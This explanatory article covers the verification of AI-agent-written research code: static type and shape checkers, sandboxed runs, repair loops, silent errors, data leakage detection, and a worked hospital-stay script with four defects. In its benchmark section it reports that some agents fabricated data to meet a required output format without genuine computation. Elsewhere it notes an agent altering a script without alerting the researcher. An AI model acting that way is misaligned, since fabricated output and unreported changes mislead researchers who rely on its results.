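# Static analysis, sandboxed runs and repair loops for research code written by AI agents, and the errors they miss

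## Research code, coding agents and silent errors

Research code is code whose output serves as evidence for a scientific claim. It may be a statistical analysis, a physical simulation, or a script that trains and scores a machine-learning model. Until recently scientists wrote nearly all of it, but coding agents now write much of it. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to write, run and edit code over many steps. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

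Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, estimates that an agent can produce thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but that a researcher may then need days or weeks to be convinced the code is accurate. Automatic checks can do some of this work. Static analysis examines the code before it runs, a sandbox confines it while it runs, and a repair loop sends it back to be fixed when it fails. However, a program can pass all these checks and still give a wrong result.

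### From a question to a paper

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that covers the whole path from a research idea to a finished paper in 23 stages. In the first eight, it narrows the topic, searches the literature and settles on two to four hypotheses. It then designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, and repairs or improves it. Three agents with different roles debate the results, and the system then continues, adjusts the experiment, or drops the approach and looks for a new hypothesis. It writes the paper in the last eight stages.

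Checks occur all along this path. First, static analysis examines the code without running it, looking for syntax errors, forbidden system calls and defects peculiar to experiments, such as a score typed into the program instead of computed. The code then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can read, write, contact and consume. If the run fails, the agent enters a repair loop, in which it reads the error, edits the code and tries again. When the system drafts the paper, it compares the numbers in the text with a registry of values from the runs, and it rejects the draft if the abstract or results contain a number missing from the registry.

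Data leakage occurs when information from the test data, or information unavailable at prediction time, reaches the model or affects its selection. In AutoResearchClaw, one of the three arguing agents, the "Methodologist", looks for leakage. This check is important but has a weaker basis than the others because it relies on a language model's judgement.

Some systems try to rebuild the code behind a published paper. *DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this in three phases: an agent condenses the paper into a plan, writes the files one by one against the plan, and then runs the code and uses the errors to correct it. Both DeepCode and AutoResearchClaw start repairs after a failed run. AutoResearchClaw also does so after a degenerate or weak result, which makes it more likely to recheck an error that weakens a result than one that supports the hypothesis. A wrong number that supports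 the hypothesis goes on to the writing stages unless one of the arguing agents objects.

### The oracle problem

A test needs an input and a judgement on whether the output is right, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out. An oracle is any independent source of the right answer that a tester can use to check an output. Web applications usually have one. For example, whoever commissions a login page can write down, before any code exists, that the right password opens the account and a wrong one does not.

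Research code often has no reliable test of whether its output is correct, which is known as the oracle problem. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) contrast this with SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents resolve reported issues in real software. People wrote the SWE-bench tests before the agent began, and the tests return pass or fail in a fixed software environment. The agent cannot edit them. When an agent reproduces a published experiment, its target is a number in a paper. An accuracy of 0.91, for example, is correct only for a particular data split, random seed, preprocessing and definition of accuracy, and the paper may leave some of these out. A faulty reimplementation can also land near 0.91 by luck, and the paper contains no test that would reject it. Original research is even harder to check because it has no published number to compare against.

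The difficulty is much older than language models. Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies from before 2013 and found five reasons why scientists lack an oracle:

- Some programs exist to find answers that nobody has yet, so at best an approximate solution is available for comparison.
- Some calculations and outputs are too complex for anyone to determine the expected result.
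- A model with inherent uncertainty may have no single correct answer for a given input.
- Exploratory work starts without firm requirements from which to derive a test.
- Floating-point arithmetic makes it hard to choose a tolerance, that is, to say how close to a reference value is close enough.

In one of the reported cases, several programs for geoscientists produced reasonable results that differed from one another in essential ways. In others, some scientists thought they had to change the physics in their model or devise a new algorithm, and later found a small fault in the code.

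Testers can find some errors without knowing the right answer for every input. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) explains three ways to do this, using the example of a function that recognises leap years. An assertion states a condition that the output must meet, such as that any year the function reports as a leap year must be divisible by 4. A metamorphic relation compares two related runs. Differential testing runs two programs that should agree and treats a disagreement as a possible fault. None of these methods can certify that an output is right. For example, a function that wrongly reports 1900 as a leap year still satisfies the assertion.

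An agent can also write tests for its own code, but these are a poor substitute for an oracle because they tend to record what the code does rather than what it should do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment on small functions in which the fault detection rate fell from 25% to about 14% when a model generated tests from faulty code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses that engineering simulations need an external oracle.

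### What counts as a silent error

A silent error is a fault that produces a plausible but wrong result without raising an error message. The program ends with exit code 0, which signals that it finished without reporting an error.

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares AI and human reviewers of data analyses. The AI reviewers caught ordinary errors that human reviewers had not raised, such as data loaded in reverse chronological order and a yearly cycle of 365 days in trading data, where a year has only about 252 trading days. In these cases the code ran without error messages but computed the wrong quantity.

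Three other failures are easy to confuse with a silent error. A crash stops the program and usually points to the line where it happened; the undefined variables that the same AI reviewers found would cause one on the next run. A security flaw exposes the computer or its data to harm but need not affect the result. For example, a script that executes any command it finds in its input file may still compute a correct average. A false statement in the text is a fault of the paper, such as a parameter value that differs from the one in the code or a figure that the code does not produce. Liu and colleagues' registry can catch a figure that no run produced, but it cannot catch a silent error, because a wrong number computed by a faulty program still has a valid record of its origin.

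Agents can complete a research coding task and still get the wrong numbers. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from early 2026 on 30 tasks that involve reproducing computational results from physics papers. The best agent, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model, scored 92% for completing what the task asked for but 21% for how well its numbers agreed with the reference data. Silent errors don't account for all of that gap, because some agents fabricated data to satisfy the required output format without doing any genuine computation, which is a separate failure.

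*Confident and Wrong* (2026) uses the term "silent semantic failure" for a software engineering problem similar to silent errors in research code, in which coding agents confidently submit patches that then fail the tests. Existing tests catch those failures, but in scientific software an error may go undetected until a skeptical person reads the code. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes language model implementations that were syntactically valid and plausible in context but semantically wrong. Automated checks alone missed one such error, which adversarial human review and extensive testing uncovered. The paper also warns that an agent implementing a model from a published description tends to copy the description's mistakes.

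A silent error can occur even when every line of code is correct. Barnes gives the example of a project in which a script in step 2 writes a data file that step 8 uses. An agent later modifies the step 2 script without alerting the researcher, which leaves the result of step 8 out of date.

### Geoffrey Chang's protein structures

Human programmers make silent errors too, and one of the best-known cases involved about ten lines of code. Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute used X-ray crystallography to determine the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two bacterial transporter proteins of a kind involved in drug resistance. *Science* published the first structure in 2001, and the group published four more papers by 2005.

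In crystallography an instrument measures the intensity of many X-ray reflections, each of which carries a label of three whole numbers (h, k, l). Software converts the intensity into an amplitude |F|. The reflections (h, k, l) and (−h, −k, −l) can differ slightly in amplitude, and this "anomalous difference",

Δ = |F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|,

helps to establish where the atoms are. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, traces the trouble to an in-house conversion program that swapped the two members of each pair. Every Δ kept its size and changed its sign.

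Jeffrey then repeated the mistake on purpose. He took data from two other proteins, reversed the sign and ran standard software on both versions. The usual quality statistics were almost the same for the original and reversed data. The software first has to locate a few heavy atoms, and it always finds two mirror-image solutions for them that fit equally well. Reversed data paired with the mirror-image solution gives a map that looks sound but is a mirror image of the protein. With high-resolution data a crystallographer could hardly miss this, because the helices turn the wrong way. Chang's first MsbA data had a resolution of only 4.5 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and at that resolution the direction of the helices is very hard to see.

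One warning sign was MsbA's high free R factor, which measures how badly a structure fits data held out from the fitting. The group attributed the high value to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the structure at once. The free R factor fell by 7 percentage points, but the structure was still wrong. The held-out data were also not fully independent. The crystal contained related copies of the molecule, so randomly chosen held-out reflections were still correlated with those used for fitting, which biases the free R factor downwards.

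Only other groups' experiments exposed the error. Korkhov and Tate (2009), in *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE*, recall that Chang's structures of EmrE were completely different from one that another group had obtained by electron microscopy in 2003. In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a well-resolved structure of a protein related to MsbA, and it contradicted Chang's. These independent structures provided the oracle that the quality statistics could not. Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006) withdrew the *Science* papers on 22 December of that year in *Retraction*, and retractions in two other journals brought the total to five papers.

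Gawrylewski reports in *Retractions unsettle structural bio* that the five retracted papers had collected 729 citations. Christopher Higgins, a researcher in the same field, said in that article that he and his colleagues had looked at the first structure and "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Chang said of his software's output, "I didn't question it then". Outsiders lacked the means to check it. Jeffrey notes that the program's source code was unavailable, and the crystallographer Thomas Terwilliger told colleagues soon after the retraction that others could have discovered the problem if the group had deposited all the data needed for a re-analysis.

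### A script with four defects

The following invented script predicts how long patients stay in hospital. It is short enough for readers to follow each defect through every check. The input file has one row per admission, with the hospital's name, the length of stay and 200 numeric measurements. The script discards incomplete rows, keeps the 20 measurements most closely related to length of stay, fits a linear model to some of the rows and prints the mean squared error on the rest (the test set).

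```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd
from sklearn.feature_selection import SelectKBest, f_regression
from sklearn.linear_model import LinearRegression
from sklearn.model_selection import train_test_split

data = pd.read_csv("admissions.csv")
data = data.remove_missing()                             # defect 1

y = data["stay"].to_numpy()                              # defect 4
X = data.drop(columns=["stay", "hospital"]).to_numpy()
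X = SelectKBest(f_regression, k=20).fit_transform(X, y)  # defect 3

X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y, random_state=0)
model = LinearRegression().fit(X_train, y_train.reshape(-1, 1))
predicted = model.predict(X_test)
error = np.mean((predicted - y_test) ** 2)               # defect 2
print("Mean squared error:", error)
```

1. **A method that does not exist.** The pandas library, which holds the table, has no method `remove_missing`; the real one is `dropna`. This defect is loud. Python stops at the line and names the missing method.
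2. **Mismatched shapes.** The shape of an array is the list of its dimensions, such as 100 rows by 3 columns. With n rows in the test set, the predictions have shape (n, 1) and the target has shape (n). The NumPy library subtracts one from the other without an error, but the result is not the list of n differences that the formula needs. This defect is silent.
3. **Selection before the split.** The script chooses its twenty measurements with the help of all rows, including those that later form the test set. This is data leakage, and it is silent.
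4. **Mixed units.** One hospital records stays in hours and the others record them in days, so a three-day stay at that hospital enters the table as 72. This too is silent, and the code alone contains no trace of it.

After an agent corrects the method name, the script exits with code 0 and prints a single number, but three defects remain. The table lists four automatic checks that might be run on such a script.

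| Check | What it takes as input | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Type and shape checks | The source code and any declared types and shapes | The tool found no operation that breaks the rules it can apply |
| Leakage detection | The source code or a record of its run | The tool found none of the leakage patterns it looks for |
| Sandboxed run | The code, its data, and limits on files, network, time and memory | The program finished within the limits and reported no error |
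| Repair loop | The code and the errors from earlier attempts | The latest version no longer produces the failures that started the loop |

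## What type and shape checks can establish

A type describes what kind of value an expression has, such as a whole number, a string or a table, and therefore which operations make sense on it. Java and C++ check types before a program runs, but Python checks them as it executes each operation, so the invented method in the hospital-stay script goes unnoticed until Python reaches that line. That takes about a second in this script, but in a training program the same error might appear only after two days of computing.

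A type checker, which is a form of static analysis, does part of this work in advance. It derives the type of each expression from the types of its parts. In the script, `pd.read_csv` returns a pandas table, so `data` is a table. Pandas tables have no `remove_missing` method, so the checker can report the line. To do this, it needs type declarations for pandas, which list the types each function accepts and returns. Developers ship these declarations with a library or in a separate package of "stubs".

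### Gradual typing

Python programmers can declare types for some variables and functions and leave the rest undeclared. *Type system concepts*, a chapter of Python's typing specification, calls this gradual typing. Where a checker cannot determine a type, it uses the type `Any`. Under the specification, a checker should not report an error on an `Any` value if some actual type in its place would avoid the error. Almost every operation is valid for some type, so in practice operations on `Any` values go unchecked.

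mypy's *Dynamically typed code*, a page in the manual of a widely used type checker, gives an example. A program puts a string into a variable of type `Any`, then copies it into a variable that should hold a whole number. mypy reports nothing and continues to treat the second variable as a number. `Any` also spreads, because whatever a program computes from an `Any` value is usually `Any` too. It often enters through function parameters without annotations and through libraries for which mypy has no declarations.

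Both could easily happen with the hospital-stay script. If mypy has no type declarations for pandas and is set to ignore missing ones, it treats `data` as `Any` and accepts the invented method. If an agent wraps the whole script in a function without annotations, mypy skips the body by default. A report of "no errors" therefore means little unless the reader knows how much of the code had known types.

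### Sound and complete checkers

Declaring every type would still not make a perfect checker possible. Suppose a checker caught every shape error and never raised a false alarm. If we take any program A that handles no arrays and add a last line that multiplies two matrices with incompatible shapes, the new program has a shape error exactly when A finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such A finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about a program's behaviour, except those with the same answer for all programs.

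Any real tool must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms, or leave some programs undecided. In the usual terms, given in lecture slides from Texas A&M, a sound static analysis finds every violation of the property it checks but may also report violations that cannot happen. A complete one reports only real violations but may miss some. For tools that examine a program while it runs, "sound" often means instead that every warning is a true bug, according to a talk abstract from SPLASH (2016), a programming conference.

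Xie, Naik and colleagues argue in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* that the value of soundness depends on how the harm from missed errors compares with the computing time and the time people spend on false alarms. The main argument for annotations is that a small amount of extra information from the programmer can, as they also note, turn an undecidable problem into one that a tool solves in time proportional to the program's length.

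A checker is sound only with respect to a particular class of errors. If a sound shape checker reports no errors, no operation will fail because of incompatible shapes, but the shapes may still not be the ones the researcher intended.

### How PyTea finds a shape error

*A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors in Deep Neural Network* (Jhoo, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes PyTea, which checks programs that use PyTorch, a library for training neural networks. A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions. PyTea first translates the Python code into a small language that keeps only each operation's effect on tensor shapes.

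PyTea then traces every path the program could take. Each branch can double the number of paths, and a network of 24 blocks with one random branch each has about 16 million paths. PyTea follows only one side of a branch if both sides give the same result, neither has side effects, and the constraints don't depend on the branch condition. It writes out loops of known length in full. For a loop over a dataset of unknown size, it considers two cases, a regular batch and a smaller batch left over at the end.

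PyTea collects constraints along each execution path. Multiplying a matrix of shape (a, b) by one of shape (c, d) requires b = c and produces shape (a, d). Reshaping an array requires the old and new shapes to hold the same number of elements. These are "soft" constraints, which a faulty program may break. The "hard" constraints describe the branches taken and the inputs, for example that an image has between one and four colour channels.

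Finally, PyTea passes the constraints to Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. There are four possible verdicts for a path:

- **Valid:** no input that satisfies the hard constraints can break a soft one.
- **Invalid:** some input can, and PyTea reports the first broken constraint and its line.
- **Unreachable:** the hard constraints contradict one another, so the program can never take this path.
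- **Don't know:** Z3 could not decide.

In one example from the paper, a layer produces 120 numbers per image and the next layer requires 80, so the constraint 120 = 80 fails for every input. Another program is written for batches of exactly 64 images, but the last batch contains only 32, so the program would run through almost the whole dataset before crashing.

Jhoo and colleagues tried PyTea on 11 example projects from PyTorch's own repository. It analysed six without changes and three more after edits to the code, each in under 2.5 seconds, but could not analyse the other two, which depend heavily on outside data libraries. It found the shape errors that the researchers had planted, and also a real fault in one project, where a greyscale image would have crashed code written for colour. Jhoo and colleagues nevertheless call PyTea a bug-finder rather than a verifier, because in principle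 it can miss errors and raise false alarms.

All of these errors would eventually stop the program, but Defect 2 in the hospital-stay script would not. Nothing in PyTea's method would lead it to report that defect, because the subtraction only requires compatible shapes, and (n, 1) and (n) are compatible for every n. Some functions do require equal shapes, and in one of the projects with a planted error, the broken constraint was that two arrays must have the same shape.

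### Assertions where inference fails

PyTea tries to do all its checking before the program runs. *Gradual Tensor Shape Checking* (Hattori, Kobayashi and Sato, 2022) presents GraTen, a tool that leaves some checks until run time. GraTen checks OCaml programs and treats a tensor's shape as part of its type.

One of their examples has a function f that divides the length of a vector by s, and a function g that accepts only vectors of length 10. GraTen infers that a program applying f and then g needs an input whose length divided by s is 10, so it rejects a call with s = 1 and a vector of length 20. The researchers then add a branch that skips f when s is 1. The shapes from the two branches are now written differently, and GraTen can no longer determine the result's length. It inserts an assertion just before g that stops the run if the vector's length is not 10. If the programmer annotates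 the shape at that point, GraTen can again check it before the run and omits the assertion, so the inserted assertions show where annotations would help.

An assertion tests the actual shapes, but only if the run reaches it. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) objects to run-time checks because a trivial mismatch may appear only after a long computation.

*Tensors Fitting Perfectly* (Paszke and Saeta, 2021) describes a tool for Swift that collects the shape assertions already written in a program and its libraries, then uses the Z3 solver to check whether they can all hold. It reports an error only when it can prove that the assertions contradict one another. In one example, the programmer asserts that an array has shape (batch, 16, 16, 5), while the other assertions imply (batch, 8, 8, 5). The tool can also work out a value that the programmer leaves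 blank. In this example, it finds that the next layer needs 8 × 8 × 5 = 320 inputs.

This approach misses more errors but gives fewer false alarms. Paszke and Saeta justify it by arguing that people often run research code once and then change or discard it, so long annotations take more effort than they save. This argument is reasonable for crashes, which researchers notice anyway, but weaker for silent errors, because the results of the first run may go into the paper.

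### A subtraction that hides the signal

Defect 2 comes from broadcasting, NumPy's way of combining arrays of different shapes. According to NumPy's documentation, NumPy compares the two shapes one dimension at a time, starting from the right. Two dimensions are compatible if they are equal or if one of them is 1, in which case NumPy stretches the dimension of length 1 to match the other. If one shape has fewer dimensions, NumPy treats the missing ones as 1.

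In the script the predictions have shape (n, 1) and the targets have shape (n). NumPy repeats the column of predictions n times and the row of targets n times, and the difference has shape (n, n). It contains every prediction minus every target, including the targets of other patients. With targets 1, 2 and 3 and perfect predictions, the squared differences are:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
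|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction 1** | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Prediction 2** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Prediction 3** | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The correct mean squared error uses only the diagonal and is 0. The script averages all nine entries and prints 12/9, or 1.33. If the model predicts 2 for everyone, each row is 1, 0, 1 and the script prints 6/9, or 0.67, so a useless model scores better than a perfect one.

This happens with any targets. Write pᵢ for the predictions, yⱼ for the targets, ȳ for the mean of the targets and V for their variance, (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − ȳ)². The script computes

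E = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢ − yⱼ)².

For a single prediction pᵢ, the average over all targets is

(1/n) Σⱼ (pᵢ − yⱼ)² = (pᵢ − ȳ)² + V,

because the deviations of the targets from their mean add up to zero and the cross term vanishes. Averaging over the predictions gives

E = V + (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − ȳ)².

V does not depend on the model, and the second term reaches its minimum of zero when every prediction equals ȳ. Perfect predictions give E = 2V, twice the error from predicting the mean for everyone.

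A neural network trained on this formula learns to predict the mean and ignore its inputs. Training in small random batches leaves a faint trace of the signal, because each patient's own target is part of the batch mean. With batches of 32, the best possible predictions keep about 1/32 of the true variation.

In the hospital-stay script, by contrast, scikit-learn fits the model correctly and only the final score is wrong. Let R² be the share of the variance V that the model explains. For a least-squares fit scored on the data used to fit it, the true error is (1 − R²)V and the faulty one is (1 + R²)V; on new data, these formulas are only approximate. A model that explains half the variance should score 0.5V, but the script would print about 1.5V. A researcher who compares this with V would conclude that the measurements carry no information about length of stay. This false conclusion looks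 like an ordinary negative result, so the researcher may have little reason to look for a bug.

PyTorch's built-in loss function warns when predictions have shape (32, 1) and targets have shape (32). The forum post *User warning incorrect target size. Sizes appear to be correct* quotes the warning: "This will likely lead to incorrect results due to broadcasting." The program still continues and ends with exit code 0. A plain subtraction in NumPy produces no warning.

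Another protection is to convert the shapes before subtracting. The code in the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) reshapes targets from (n) to (n, 1), which works because the book's networks produce predictions of shape (n, 1). If an agent copied those lines into a program whose predictions had shape (n), they would cause a shape mismatch instead of preventing one.

### The declaration that catches it

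The formula for mean squared error pairs each prediction with one target, so both arrays should have the same shape. Pyrefly's *Tensor Shapes* describes an experimental feature of Pyrefly, a Python type checker, that can express this:

```python
def mean_squared_error[N: IntVar](
    predicted: np.ndarray[[N]],
    target: np.ndarray[[N]],
) -> float: ...
```

Here `N` stands for any length, but it must be the same in both places. If a checker can determine that `predicted` has shape (n, 1), it can reject the call, because the declaration allows only one dimension.

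In the hospital-stay script, though, the predictions come from scikit-learn. Pyrefly publishes shape declarations for NumPy, JAX and PyTorch, so without further annotations it may have no shape for the result of `model.predict`, and gradual typing would then let the call through. An assertion avoids this problem:

```python
assert predicted.shape == y_test.shape
```

A shape check stops the script before the faulty subtraction. A metamorphic test can also catch the defect. Shuffling the predictions among the patients should greatly increase a good model's error, but here it leaves the computed error E unchanged.

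Shape declarations must come from the formula. If an agent reads the faulty code and declares `predicted` as (N, 1) and `target` as (N), the annotations match the code and the checker reports no error.

### Equal shapes, different meanings

Comparing shapes cannot distinguish two axes of the same length. Hattori and colleagues mention that mixing up the height and width of square images raises no error but makes a neural network perform worse. Symbolic dimensions help in some cases. If a function takes an (H, W) image and is declared to return an (H, W) image but returns (W, H), a checker can report the mismatch, even if both dimensions are 224 in every run. But if the program swaps the axes of a 224 by 224 image before the call, the shapes still match.

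Symbols do not help with a square matrix whose rows and columns stand for the same things. Take two states of a patient, "stable" and "critical". A stable patient stays stable with probability 0.9 and becomes critical with probability 0.1; from critical, each outcome has probability 0.5. The transition matrix is

P = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.5, 0.5]].

For a patient who starts stable, multiplying (1, 0) by P gives the right probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. With P transposed, the result is 0.9 and 0.5, which has the same shape but adds up to 1.4. An assertion that the values must sum to 1 would catch this case. PyTea's rule for transposing an array tracks only the shape of the result, not how the values move inside it.

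A wrong formula can also produce a result with the right shape. If the script left out the square in mean squared error, positive and negative errors would cancel, but the result would still be a single number. The sign error in Geoffrey Chang's conversion program swapped two amplitudes, which changed neither their types nor the shape of the data. Choosing measurements before the split (defect 3) does not alter any shape either, and finding it requires checks for methodological faults.

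Wrong units are another such case, but type systems can catch them more directly. Microsoft's F# language lets programmers attach a unit of measure to a number's type. Addition requires equal units, while multiplication and division combine them, so a distance in metres divided by a time in seconds has the unit metres per second. If hours and days are separate units, adding 72 hours to 3 days is a type error until the programmer converts one to the other. F# removes the units after the check, so they do not slow the program down. In Python, the Pint library attaches units to values at run time and converts between compatible ones.

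The main drawback of checking units is the work of declaring them for inputs and constants and carrying them through libraries that accept only plain numbers. Defect 4 also shows a limit that annotating the code cannot remove. The file contains numbers without units, so if a researcher declares the whole column as days, the one hospital's 72 hours become 72 days, and the type is still valid. Units help here only if someone knows that this hospital records hours and converts its rows separately. They also cannot distinguish two quantities that share a unit, such as length of stay and time since the last admission.

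### Type checkers and coding agents

Type errors are convenient feedback for a coding agent because they identify a line and don't require a full run of the code. The PyCon DE talk *Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development* recommends them because agents often miss necessary updates when they restructure code, or ignore that a value may be missing. It describes three ways to connect the type checker Pyrefly to an agent. A "skill" is a text file that tells the agent when and how to run the checker. A hook runs a command automatically at a set point in the agent's work, and a language server supplies errors through the protocol that code editors use.

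Agents can also write the shape annotations. *Tensor Shapes in the Type System* (2026), a talk by a Pyrefly developer, describes using an agent to add shapes to existing PyTorch models. The agent annotates a model, grades its own work on type coverage and other measures, and decides whether to try again. Two attempts were usually enough. The speaker also found that the agent underestimated what the type system could express and had to be encouraged to try. This is a developer's account of their own tool, and type coverage measures how much of the code has known types, not whether the declared shapes match the researcher's intention. Annotations that describe the existing code are right for models that already work, but in new research code they can preserve a mistake.

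Another approach gives the model the shapes before it writes any code. *MusaCoder* (2026) trains models to translate PyTorch code into GPU programs. Such models often make mistakes on operations that change shapes, and one wrong shape also makes the memory positions that depend on it wrong. *MusaCoder* therefore extracts the shapes automatically from the PyTorch program and places them in the training examples, just before the translation.

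### Failures between files

A change can have correct types in every file and still not fit the rest of the project. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 336 pieces of code that two language models generated for 60 tasks in existing web applications. They built detectors for "structural failures", in which the code contradicts something elsewhere in the project, such as a setting that no configuration file declares, a package that doesn't exist, or two files that use different names for the same field.

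The detectors found 67 such failures in 42 of the 336 pieces. Type checkers caught two of them, both in functions that were declared to return a value but did not always return one. Tests, security scanners and simple text searches caught none, so the baseline checks missed the other 65. Type checkers missed the missing settings, for example, because looking up a setting by name passes a type check whether or not the setting is defined.

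More context did not reliably reduce failures. The models produced 8 failures in 96 attempts when they received only the task description, 24 in 72 when they also received ten files chosen for their similarity to the task, and 18 in 72 when they received the files the task required.

The 67 faults include only those that Mothukuri and Parizi's own detectors found, so the figure of 65 out of 67 does not mean that type checkers miss 97% of all faults in AI-written code. They manually confirmed every finding only in categories that make up 20 of the 67. The models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and current agents can search a project and run its code. Many of the failures also produce visible errors when the code runs. In Python, for example, a strict lookup of a missing setting crashes the program as soon as it is reached.

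Research projects have similar connections between files, but breaking one may not raise an error. The hospital-stay script finds its data through a file name and a column name, which a type checker treats as ordinary strings. If another script changes the `stay` column from days to hours, all the types and shapes in the analysis remain the same.

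## How data leakage is detected in code

Defect 3 in the hospital-stay script breaks the rule that nothing used to build a model may depend on the data later used to evaluate it. Researchers usually divide their data into three sets for this reason. They fit the model to the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end.

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, describe three ways of breaking the rule that a tool can find from the code alone:

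- **Overlap leakage:** the training and test data share rows. A wrong variable name can cause this. So can a program that adds copies of rare cases before it splits the data, because copies of one case may then land on both sides.
- **Preprocessing leakage:** the program computes something from all the rows, such as a column's mean, and uses it to prepare the training data. Defect 3 is of this kind.
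- **Multi-test leakage:** the program scores several models on the same test data. If the researcher keeps the best one, those data have served as validation data and no independent test remains.

To repair defect 3, the script must split the data first and choose the measurements from the training rows only:

```python
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y, random_state=0)
selector = SelectKBest(f_regression, k=20).fit(X_train, y_train)
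X_train = selector.transform(X_train)
X_test = selector.transform(X_test)
```

### Choosing variables from pure noise

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, gives the classic demonstration of how much this order matters. Stanford's course page *K-fold cross-validation* presents a version of it as the wrong way to cross-validate. Cross-validation divides the data into parts, holds out each part in turn, and uses it to score a model fitted to the others. The textbook simulates 50 people in two equal classes, with 5,000 predictors made of random numbers. Because the predictors are unrelated to the classes, the true error of any classifier is 50%.

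The simulation first picks the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the classes across all 50 people. It then cross-validates a classifier that gives each person the class of the most similar person in the training data. Over 50 repetitions, the average apparent error was 3%.

The correlation between a random predictor and the classes has a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n people, or 0.14 here. The best 100 of 5,000 predictors are the top 2%, so by chance alone each has a correlation of roughly 0.33 or more. These chance correlations also appear in the held-out data, because those data were used to choose the predictors.

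scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices* has a similar example with a single split. It keeps the best 25 of 10,000 random columns for 200 rows and gets an accuracy of 0.76, an apparent error of 24% where the true error is again about 50%.

The hospital-stay script keeps 20 of 200 measurements, a much milder selection. Even if none of the measurements were related to length of stay, the chosen ones would show correlations stronger than about 1.64/√n, where n is the number of admissions. This threshold is 0.08 with 400 admissions and 0.008 with 40,000, so the leak would hardly matter in a large dataset. Because of defect 2, the printed score also doesn't depend on which prediction belongs to which patient, so the leak can't improve it until someone repairs the subtraction.

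### Following the data through a program

Yang and colleagues' tool uses static analysis to infer which variables hold training data and which hold test data, since nothing in Python marks them. It first rewrites the program so that every assignment creates a new name. The hospital-stay script assigns `X` twice, so the analysis treats the table before selection and the table after it as two variables. A type checker, Pyright, helps identify which variables are datasets and which library a method belongs to.

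The tool then traces how each dataset flows into the next. Yang and colleagues read the documentation of common libraries and labelled functions by what they do to rows. An operation that treats each row separately cannot carry information between rows. They also regard removing rows as harmless in practice. An operation that combines rows is suspect, and one that creates new rows from old ones makes a later split unreliable.

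| Step in the hospital-stay script | How the analysis would treat it |
|---|---|
| `dropna` (the corrected defect 1) | Removes rows; harmless |
| `SelectKBest(...).fit_transform` | Combines all rows to choose columns; suspect |
| `train_test_split` | Produces two datasets from one source |
| `LinearRegression().fit` | Marks its input as training data |
| `model.predict` | Marks its input as evaluation data |

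The tool next identifies which datasets are related, meaning they may share rows. A dataset is related to whatever the program derived it from. Two datasets with a common source are harder to judge, because they could be the two parts of a proper split or two versions of the same table. The tool treats them as a proper split unless one came from a row-by-row operation, which keeps every row of the source, or the source already contained duplicate rows. This guess is wrong for a program that trains on rows 1 to 100 and tests on rows 51 onward.

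The tool links datasets to models through the `fit` and `predict` calls. Validation and test data go through the same functions, so the tool distinguishes them by how often the program uses them for evaluation. It classifies data used once as test data and data used repeatedly as validation data.

After that, the tool finds leakage by matching patterns. It reports overlap when a model's training data are related to all of its evaluation data, and multi-test leakage when no model in the program has test data of its own. It reports preprocessing leakage when the training data contain a result computed across rows that are related to the evaluation data. The hospital-stay script fits this last pattern because `X_train` contains columns that the script chose using the rows in `X_test`.

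### How accurate it is, and how common leakage was

Yang and colleagues checked the tool against 100 randomly chosen notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its output. One researcher labelled the notebooks by hand and took any disagreements with the tool to a second researcher. They corrected seven labels, which shows that experts can miss leakage even when they are looking for it. Because they reviewed only disagreements, they would not have noticed an error that the labeller and the tool both made.

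The tool could analyse 94 of the notebooks. It raised 41 warnings, of which 40 were right, a precision of 97.6%. It found 40 of the 59 leaks in those notebooks, a recall of 67.8%. Unsupported libraries accounted for six of the 19 misses. The paper's headline figure is an accuracy of 92.9%, which counts three yes-or-no verdicts for each notebook. Accuracy overstates how well the tool detects leaks, because most verdicts are "no leak" and a program that never raised a warning would score 79%. Precision and recall are more useful here. A warning from this tool is nearly always worth acting on, but the tool misses about a third of leaks.

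They then ran it on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub repositories created in September 2021, which took about three seconds per notebook. The table gives the percentage of notebooks with at least one warning.

| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing | Overlap | Multi-test | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107,603 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 18.5 | 29.6 |
| In popular repositories | 920 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 15.9 | 20.9 |
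| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Course assignments | 7,576 | 13.9 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 33.0 |

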